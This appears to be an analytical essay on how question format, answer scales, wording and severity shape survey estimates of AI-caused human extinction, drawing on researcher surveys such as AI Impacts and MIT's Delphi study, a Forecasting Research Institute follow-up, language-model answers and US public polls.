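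Participants chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Another 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

How much people's estimates changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

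| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about it. The result for experts is weak because it depends on only two people who changed their answers. The trend across the whole audience is much stronger.

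People who came to hear about a book with that title already knew the outcome would be bad, so any effect of simply knowing its severity was already in their first answers. Before answering again, they spent an hour hearing arguments and thinking about extinction. Newcomers' answers changed most, as we would expect if the arguments caused the rise, because more of the arguments were new to them. But an hour of thinking about the death of everyone they know would probably also affect newcomers more than people who have thought about it for years.

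Participants also became more confident in their answers, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people changed their beliefs. It is some evidence that participants weren't only being polite to the speaker, although Kestin and Soares accept that social pressure may have raised the answers. It doesn't show whether people were responding to the argument or to fear, since a frightening talk can also leave people feeling sure.

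### Percentages and one-in-X chances

The largest change in estimates of extinction came from a different answer format. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of 912 college graduates that the institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample read ten examples of known probabilities and then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

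| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As a one-in-X chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For comparison, severity raised estimates by about three points in most of the laboratory experiments that found an effect. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

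Everyone dies in both versions of the question, so a difference in severity cannot explain the drop. Severity could still have raised the answers on both scales, and the comparison would not reveal it.

The ratio between the estimates for AI extinction and for all extinction changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI extinction was two-fifths of the median for all extinction when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in one-in-X chances. These are ratios between group medians, which may differ from the shares that individuals had in mind. Still, they suggest that the public has a fairly stable view of how AI compares with extinction risks as a whole, and hardly any view of how large those risks are. The commenter thought that some people want to say that AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and that they express this with wildly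 different numbers depending on the format. On this view, these people produce a number for the survey, and believed neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million beforehand.

That makes it hard to say which figure is better, though the lower one may look more sober. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish a 1-in-30-million chance of an unprecedented event from a 1-in-30,000 chance. Percentages are awkward for such small risks, since 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%, which few people would think to type. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends considering frequencies, such as 5 in every 100 people, for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

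The same paper warns against comparing one-in-X figures with different values of X. Readers may take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Someone who makes that mistake when filling in a blank could write a very large X to express a great danger. This may have lowered the follow-up's medians somewhat, but it could explain the whole drop only if a large part of the sample got the scale backwards, even after seeing a coin toss and a lightning strike on it.

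### The scale or the examples?

The follow-up changed the answer scale and added examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. The examples may have worked through *anchoring*, in which a number people have already seen pulls their own answer towards it. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are fairly close to the 1 in 10 million given for the newborn president. Someone who decides that extinction by AI must be rarer than that, but has no idea by how much, might well just double or triple the 10 million.

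The commenter who raised the result suspected that the answer scale itself caused the drop. In everyday life, people see odds for tiny chances, as in a lottery, and percentages mostly for chances between 5% and 95%, as in an election. So 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high, though they are equal. The commenter expected the drop to appear even with very few examples. Another forum member thought a list of very rare events would matter more than the change to odds, and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. Together with the institute's surveys, the experiment would fill all four cells of this table.

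| | No examples, or fairly common ones | Very rare examples included |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The original survey, without examples | Proposed: coin landing tails 50%, death by lightning 0.0003%, newborn becoming president 0.00001% |
| One-in-X | Proposed: coin landing tails 1 in 2, die landing on five 1 in 6, death in a car accident 1 in 100 | The follow-up |

If people still gave tiny chances when answering in percentages after reading about lightning and presidents, the examples would explain the low answers. The scale would explain them if people gave tiny one-in-X chances after reading only about coins, dice and car accidents. Both could contribute, in which case the drop in each proposed version would show roughly how much each did. The commenter who suspected the scale agreed that the experiment would be interesting.

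Asking about an equally unlikely but harmless event on both scales would help even more with the severity question. If the median for that event also fell from a few percent to one in many millions, dread would not be needed to explain the high percentages for AI extinction.

### Would experts change their answers too?

The result matters more if it applies to specialists, because their estimates have more influence on public debate. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the difference had surprised the team but probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had views on these risks, so the wording could influence them less. Superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities and less likely to treat a percentage and its equivalent odds differently.

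The commenter agreed with the employee that superforecasters and experts would be less affected than the public, but objected that nobody knew how much less. The public's answers had fallen by nearly six *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). If superforecasters' answers fell by three and experts' by four, both groups would be less affected than the public, but their risk estimates would still fall by factors of 1,000 and 10,000.

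In that hypothetical case, the gap between the groups would also change. The experts' 3% for AI extinction would become 0.0003%, or about 1 in 333,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.00038%, or about 1 in 263,000. The experts' estimate would then be slightly lower than the superforecasters'. These numbers are only an illustration, and it is just as possible that neither group would change its answers much. But if one group is more sensitive to the scale than the other, the size of the gap might depend partly on the scale.

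The form of a question affects even experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers about when machines would reach various abilities. In one version, they gave the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. In the other, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both versions ask about the same beliefs, but the answers differed systematically on every prediction question. The survey concerned dates rather than tiny probabilities, so it doesn't show how far an expert's estimate of extinction would move.

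Forecasting experience may not protect people either. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that most evidence on how to ask for forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on such questions. Someone can be excellent at telling 30% from 40% but have had little practice telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

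The employee said that the institute had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. Forum readers suggested having forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down, to avoid anchoring them to lightning strikes. They also suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics might not realise that they are attributing four-fifths of the risk to natural pandemics.

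### Lists of options

The AI Impacts poll is a cleaner test of the answer scale, because it varied how people answered without adding examples of rare events. People typed a probability in a box, moved a slider or clicked a button showing a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates, even before they had read any argument. Nathan Young, who helped write the arguments, suspected that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

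A forum critic had made the same complaint about another survey, which asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI and offered 33 options. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. The critic argued that people would take such a list as a sign that low answers are normal. Small values also came first, and the critic had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, but doubted that the order mattered much.

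A list with fewer small values isn't necessarily neutral. The Harvard survey had only one option below 5%, and Kestin and Soares counted it as 2.5% even for someone who thought the risk was one in a million. The middle option was 40–60%, labeled "roughly a coin flip", and it was also the median answer before the talk.

The other starting figures are also close to what an even spread of answers over the seven options would give, which is a mean of 50%, with 57% of people choosing 40% or higher. The real audience had a mean of 50.5%, and 57% chose 40% or higher. They weren't clicking at random, because 61% picked the same option again after the event, and random clicking would produce a match only one time in seven. A self-selected audience with a wide range of firm opinions could also give these results. But an audience spread evenly over the critic's list of 33 options would have had a median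 of 20%, so the high starting point at Harvard may be partly due to the options, as well as to the kind of people who chose to attend.

Numbers inside a message can have a similar influence. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Participants read in it that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had started at 11%, so most people's own estimates were already higher than the experts' figure. Readers suggested that participants had moved towards the 5%. That could be anchoring, but it would also be reasonable for someone who had assumed that experts were more worried.

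Another reader doubted that the starting median of 11% reflected real beliefs. It means that half of the participants put the chance of doom at about one in nine or higher, and the reader thought the world would look quite different if the typical person expected that. The argument is not decisive, because people do ignore risks they believe in, but it is a further reason to treat a credence stated in a quick poll as partly a product of the poll.

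### Changing severity alone

To isolate the effect of severity, researchers would need to leave out the arguments and control the answer scale. They could describe an escaped AI system in a warehouse to one group and one in a power grid to another, then ask half of each group for a percentage and half for a one-in-X chance. The one-in-X answers would help to show whether severity adds percentage points to an estimate or multiplies it. Adding three percentage points to a chance of 1 in 30 million would raise it to about 1 in 33, whereas a fall in X of about a fifth would fit multiplication better. A separate rating of worry, like the 0-to-10 scale in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, would help to show whether people had reported their concern instead of a probability.

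No study found so far has varied only the severity of an AI outcome and measured the probability that people give it.

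## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, which ran the poll on arguments about AI, has also surveyed AI researchers since 2016. These surveys include a small experiment on wording, in which randomly chosen groups of researchers answer slightly different questions about the same outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 people replied. Near the end of the survey, each answered one of three versions of the widely cited question about human extinction or severe disempowerment.

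| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

### A narrower event with a higher estimate

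If humans fail to control AI and die out as a result, AI advances have caused human extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, such as by helping people build a weapon that killed everyone. The event in the second question is therefore one way for the event in the first to happen, and can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 points higher. The same thing happened in 2022, when 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

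Severity can't explain this difference, because the outcome is the same in both questions. The difference is about as large as the rise in estimates when apples were poisonous instead of sour in the orchard experiments. A few words about the cause of a disaster can therefore change estimates as much as severity did in those experiments.

AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different people at random, so no individual contradicted themselves. The difference is unlikely to come from the second group happening to be more pessimistic. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1% of the time, and the gap in 2022 was in the same direction.

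The median doubled because many people gave round numbers, but this doesn't explain why the mean rose. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when more than half of people answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second. Since such a small shift doubled the median, the mean, which rose by about a fifth, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

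The remaining explanation is the wording. "Human inability to control" AI suggests how extinction would happen, and an event may seem more likely when people can picture its cause. Psychologists call it the *conjunction fallacy* when someone rates a detailed scenario as more likely than a general event that includes it. Researchers who read only about "future AI advances" had to think of the routes to extinction themselves and may have missed some. The third question fits this explanation. It also describes a narrower event than the first, but it adds a deadline instead of a cause, and its mean was lower, as it should be for a narrower event.

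The second question can also be misread. It mentions human inability to control AI almost as a settled fact, so some people may have estimated how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI. That probability could be higher than the answer to the first question without any inconsistency. The survey can't separate this misreading from the tendency to judge an outcome more likely when it comes with a good story.

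### Extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes

The survey also allows a version of the test that compares extinction with a broader class of disasters. Earlier in the survey, all respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The options ran from "extremely good", with a surge in human flourishing as the example, through mildly good, neutral and mildly bad, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

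The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances. Taken at face value, this means practically every extremely bad outcome would be extinction or something close to it. Grace and her colleagues lean towards this reading. It would leave almost no probability for a lasting worldwide dictatorship, or for a war that killed billions but left survivors in charge of their own future.

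A severity effect could produce this result if dread inflates estimates for the very worst events more than for other terrible ones, because people would then give extinction too large a share of the whole category. But the category's label also mentions human extinction, so anyone who dreads extinction would have had it in mind both times, and dread would have raised both answers. Respondents may also have treated the two questions as the same and repeated their answer. We would expect equal medians in either case, so they are very weak evidence for a severity effect and no evidence against one.

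A better version of the test would ask about extinction alone, without disempowerment, and leave extinction out of the broader category's label. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 to answer criticism of the surveys, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She thinks it may be a small part, because some respondents wrote about other dangers when they had the chance. If so, the survey is weaker evidence about the effect of imagining everyone's death than headlines about extinction imply.

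The means differ much more than the medians. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, so a part was again rated more likely than the whole. This is stranger because the question about "extremely bad" outcomes assumed that advanced machines would exist. People answering the extinction question could doubt that, which should have lowered their estimates.

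A reader quoted in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that the answers would be consistent if some researchers thought severe disempowerment was good. A few may well think so, perhaps because they would trust a wise machine to govern better than people do, but it seems unlikely that enough of them do to explain a seven-point gap. The survey data are public and nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so one could count how many people gave the part a higher probability than the whole.

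### Dividing up 100%

The format of the question may explain some of the gap. When people divide 100% among a list of options, they tend to start from an even split and adjust it too little, an effect called *partition dependence*. With five options, an even split gives 20% to each, so the effect raises probabilities below 20% and lowers those above it. For example, someone who believes the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 1%, but moves only four-fifths of the way there from 20%, will report 4.8%, which is almost exactly the survey's median. Someone who believes the chance is 60% and adjusts by the same proportion will report 52%.

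Listing an outcome as a separate option can raise the probability people give it, however bad the outcome is. "Extremely good" outcomes, at the other end of the list, had a median of 10%, and the list could have inflated that too. If AI Impacts had split the last option into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes", the two together would probably have received a higher probability than the single option did.

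A question about a single event also has an even split, 50% for yes and 50% for no. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 1%, but moves only four-fifths of the way there from 50%, will report 10.8%, which is six points more than they would report on the list. This difference is close to the gap between the means. The list also limits high answers more directly, because someone who wants to give 70% to extinction has only 30% left for everything else.

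This explanation has two weaknesses. If everyone adjusted in this way, the medians should differ too, and they don't. The gap was also much smaller in 2022, when the means were 14% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 15.7% for the extinction question. The 2022 extinction figure is imprecise, since only 149 people answered that question. But the format had not changed, so it can't explain why the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9% in a year.

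### The MIT Delphi study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to divide up probability in the same way for many more risks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, though each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising their own.

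Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts still put the chance at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

These numbers are less alarming than they look beside a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline, because "catastrophic" covers far milder events here. Under MIT FutureTech's published definitions, it includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and a global loss of privacy. Experts had to use the highest level that any of these harms reached, so if they added up losses over the five years, a type of fraud that cost $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Axios' *These 5 AI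 risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out the financial threshold and reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions".

The scale also has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. An expert who expected losses of $50 billion had to choose between a level that was too low and one that was too high.

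Partition dependence could have a large effect on these results. An expert with no idea what to expect might put 20 points on each level, and so give catastrophe a 20% chance. The highest average chance of catastrophe in the study is barely above 20%. The experts did not simply spread their points evenly, since an even spread has an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale and the most serious risks scored about 3.5. But the true chance of catastrophe from some of the 24 risks may be far below 5%, and a format that starts people near 20% is poorly suited to measuring chances that small.

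Asking about 24 risks separately makes the problem worse, because a small overestimate for each risk adds up to a large one for AI as a whole. If the risks were independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 90% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the experts didn't estimate the overall chance and the same event could count under several risks.

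The study can't directly test for a severity effect, because nobody knows how the points should have been distributed. Still, dread is unlikely to explain all of the high figures. Assuming precautions were in place, the experts gave environmental harm the same 12% chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, although an expert quoted on the environment wrote about energy use and pressure on resources, which are not especially frightening. The experts' worries also differed from their estimates. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth for severity. This comparison is loose, because the experts chose from the full list of risks but estimated severity only in their own fields.

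Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered how much the probabilities would change if the experts had to consider all causes of such harm instead of only AI. If they stayed about the same, he thought, AI might merely have become associated with risks that existed anyway. This check is useful for the same reason as the comparison between extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes. Catastrophes caused by AI are only some of all catastrophes, so experts who gave both the same probability would be implying that nothing else could cause one.

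### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

After the 2023 results made headlines, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

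The survey's results partly answer both complaints. People were told to assume such machines would exist in the question with five outcomes but not in the three extinction questions, yet the extinction questions had the higher means. The extinction questions came later, so people may still have had the assumption in mind, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the high numbers. As for van Erven's complaint, the question that named a mechanism got higher estimates than the others. A more specific survey might therefore have produced more alarming headlines, although a detailed scenario could also help people notice reasons it wouldn't happen.

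Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis. This objection is harder to answer, and Grace largely agrees with it. In the FAQ, she describes the experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable. She defends collecting them because people often used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and because governments have to base their decisions on someone's guesses.

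Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that much of it went on paying respondents $50 each to make the sample more representative, which would be an odd expense for someone who wanted a biased result. This is a good answer to a charge of rigging, but it doesn't address the subtler worry that people who already take extinction seriously will choose questions that make it seem natural to expect.

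The objection most clearly relevant to the numbers is about who replied. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to answer. She also criticised it for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace replies that worried researchers had little opportunity to select themselves into the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Compared with researchers in general, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, people with at least 1,000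 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

These figures support Mitchell's suspicion that prominent researchers were less likely to reply. But this probably had little effect on the estimates, because the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction than others, so including more of them might have raised the overall figure. The main limitation of the comparison is that it covers careers and demographics but not opinions, so a researcher who deleted the invitation because the subject seemed silly could have had the same profile as one who replied.

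A small difference in who chose to reply could have changed the 5% median. In the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Suppose only half of the researchers contacted would have done so. The survey would still have got its result if 17% of that half and 13% of the other half had replied. The true median could then be slightly below 5%, but bringing it down to a tiny fraction of a percent would take a far larger difference in response rates. A separate team's 2019 survey, with 524 researchers, found a median of 2% for the same category.

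Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn others, and their median for the extinction questions was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. Concern could explain the difference, but so could greater familiarity with arguments about AI safety.

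The FAQ also discusses whether people write 5% when they mean something much smaller, as the public's one-in-X answers might suggest. Grace thinks that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so the median would still be 5%. This addresses rounding, but it doesn't rule out that some people who wrote 5% had no particular number in mind and picked one that sounded small.

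### Worry without a number

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities because they think asking for forecasts hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In 2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation were all more common.

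This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see happening. Grace also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues' survey for its low response rate, which she puts at 4%. They report 7.6%, but that matches the share of invitees who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

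Together, the two surveys are some evidence that fear of extinction isn't behind most researchers' estimates. If it were, we would expect more of them to name extinction as their main worry. But the surveys had different samples, and asking people for a single worry doesn't measure how much they dread the things they didn't mention. Dread could still explain the highest estimates, which pull up the mean. Views about the technology also seem to matter. About 5% of the researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

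AI Impacts' own questions about concern are less informative. In its 2023 survey, it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that respondents could have been thinking of how likely a scenario was, how disastrous it would be, or both.

AI Impacts ran a newer wave of its survey in 2024, and the results could show whether the pattern in the three extinction questions has lasted. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results should be out soon, and the FAQ also describes them as coming soon. They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the latest available answers in the series are three years old.

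### The same question for language models

In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question about future AI advances to 241 language models, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers. The models learned from human writing, which probably included the survey question and its published results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources. If severity has inflated the estimates that people publish, the models will have learned the inflated numbers, so even if they have no human fear of death, their answers may not show what the evidence supports without it. Their close agreement adds little evidence, because many of them share training data and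 their developers use similar methods to shape their answers. In the same message, Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause from a list that included loss of control over AI, so they were given possible mechanisms along with the question, unlike the researchers who answered it.

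## Public polls on AI and human extinction

Opinion polls about AI produce much larger percentages than surveys of AI researchers, mainly because the two measure different things. AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability and reported the median. Most pollsters ask people to choose a phrase, such as "somewhat likely" or "very concerned", and report how many chose it. If 53% of people call a disaster likely, the poll doesn't show what probability they had in mind, which could be 30% or 90%.

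American results also vary a great deal with what the pollster asks. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and the magazine The Argument both asked about likelihood; Jain (2026) describes The Argument's poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Politico asked about the size of the risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked for a probability in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, so their 5% is a median, not a share of people.

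| Poll | Date | People | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
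| Quinnipiac | Released September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Coleman and colleagues | Published 2024 | 2,147 people in the US and China, over five studies | The chance of human extinction this century, from any cause | US median of 5% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published three days after Politico's polling ended, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Most also want to slow AI development but not stop it. Harm could mean anything from financial loss to mass killing, so this worry is much broader than a fear of extinction.

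### What "likely" means

Yahoo/YouGov found about twice as many people who expected the worst as The Argument did seven months later. The wording is a better explanation for this gap than a change in opinion. "Destroy humanity" can cover the ruin of civilisation or of whatever makes people human, while extinction means that everyone dies. Opinion probably didn't shift that much between the two polls, because YouGov's long-running question about concern got similar results in June 2025 and April 2026.

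Yahoo/YouGov also didn't let people answer "not sure", and leaving out that option can turn a minority into a majority. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, 45% were concerned and 18% chose "not sure". Without the unsure people, the concerned share would have been 54%, almost the same as Yahoo/YouGov's 53%.

The other predictions in the Yahoo/YouGov question are a further reason for caution. Between 53% and 64% of people called each of the five predictions likely. These included the hopeful prediction that AI would help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change (60%), so an outcome didn't have to be frightening for most people to call it likely. At least 24% must have called it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence (61%) and that it would become too advanced for humans to control (63%), although these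 predictions are hard to reconcile. In a separate question, only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least about 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect a mostly negative effect.

If "likely" means a better than even chance, the 53% also conflicts with Coleman and colleagues' median of 5% for all causes of extinction together. When more than half of people think AI is likely to destroy humanity, the median probability must be above 50%. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also gave 5% when they answered in percentages, but only one in 15 million when they answered in odds.

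Different deadlines could explain some of this disagreement. Coleman and colleagues asked about this century, while Yahoo/YouGov asked about any point in the future. Deadlines do change people's answers. In April 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. Someone could consistently give extinction a 5% chance this century and call it likely in the long run. If the chance is 5% in every century, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving ten centuries (0.95 to the tenth power) and less than an even chance of surviving fourteen. To say the same about AI alone, they would have to think that AI causes most of the risk and stays just as dangerous for more than a thousand years, which few respondents can have had in mind.

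### Risk, fear and headlines

The word "risk" in Politico's question covers severity as well as probability. A patient told that an operation has a 2% chance of killing them may well call that a significant risk, but wouldn't say they are likely to die. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of destroying humanity could choose "significant" for the same reason, without exaggerating the probability.

The strongest answer is ambiguous too. According to The Express Tribune, 17% of people called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the 17% as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which a person can believe while still thinking it very unlikely to happen.

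Landymore's title also presents a judgment about risk as an emotion, as does Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Politico asked people how large the risk was, not whether they were afraid, and "moderate" was the most common answer among the 63%.

### Concern about a possibility

The question pollsters have repeated most often comes from YouGov (2023), which asks how much "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" concerns people. Critics object that the question mixes how likely extinction is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million might answer "not at all concerned" if they are thinking about the odds, and "very concerned" if thinking about the outcome. Some people may also choose "very concerned" to signal that extinction would be terrible.

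This mixture can look like a severity effect even when nobody has misjudged a probability. Other things being equal, people should be more concerned about worse outcomes. But a reader who treats concern as a rough measure of probability will conclude that people think those outcomes are more likely.

Quinnipiac's wording makes it even easier to express concern, because people only had to be somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. This may be why the question got the highest figure of all. People may also have been thinking of human misuse rather than a machine takeover, since 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

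YouGov first asked its extinction question in April 2023 and tried to improve it within days, partly in response to criticism on social media. Before asking about extinction, the original poll had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI research, and had mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In a new poll of 1,000 people, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the extinction questions. It also added a screening question on how likely AI was to end humanity, and asked only those who didn't answer "impossible" how concerned they were.

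None of this changed the share of people who were concerned, which was 46% in both polls. The 10% who answered "impossible" would probably have said they weren't concerned anyway. The screening question does answer the complaint that asking about "the possibility" assumes there is one, but it doesn't separate likelihood from severity, because people who think the chance is tiny still have to say how concerned they are.

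### Nine ways for humanity to end

The new poll covered nine possible causes of human extinction, so it is a version of the test that compares AI with other risks while holding the death toll fixed. For six of the causes, YouGov's article reports both how likely respondents thought they were and how concerned respondents were about them.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
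|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The outcome in every row is human extinction, so its severity can't explain why people thought nuclear weapons were a more likely cause than AI, and AI more likely than aliens. Severity could still have raised the ratings for every cause. A quarter of Americans said aliens were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which suggests that some people will say this about almost any extinction scenario, perhaps out of dread or carelessness.

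Concern doesn't simply follow likelihood either. Far fewer people were concerned about an act of God ending humanity than thought it likely, perhaps because believers see such an ending as just or impossible to prevent. The study *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports that a third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetime. According to the School of Social Ecology at the University of California, Irvine, people who thought divine forces controlled the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures.

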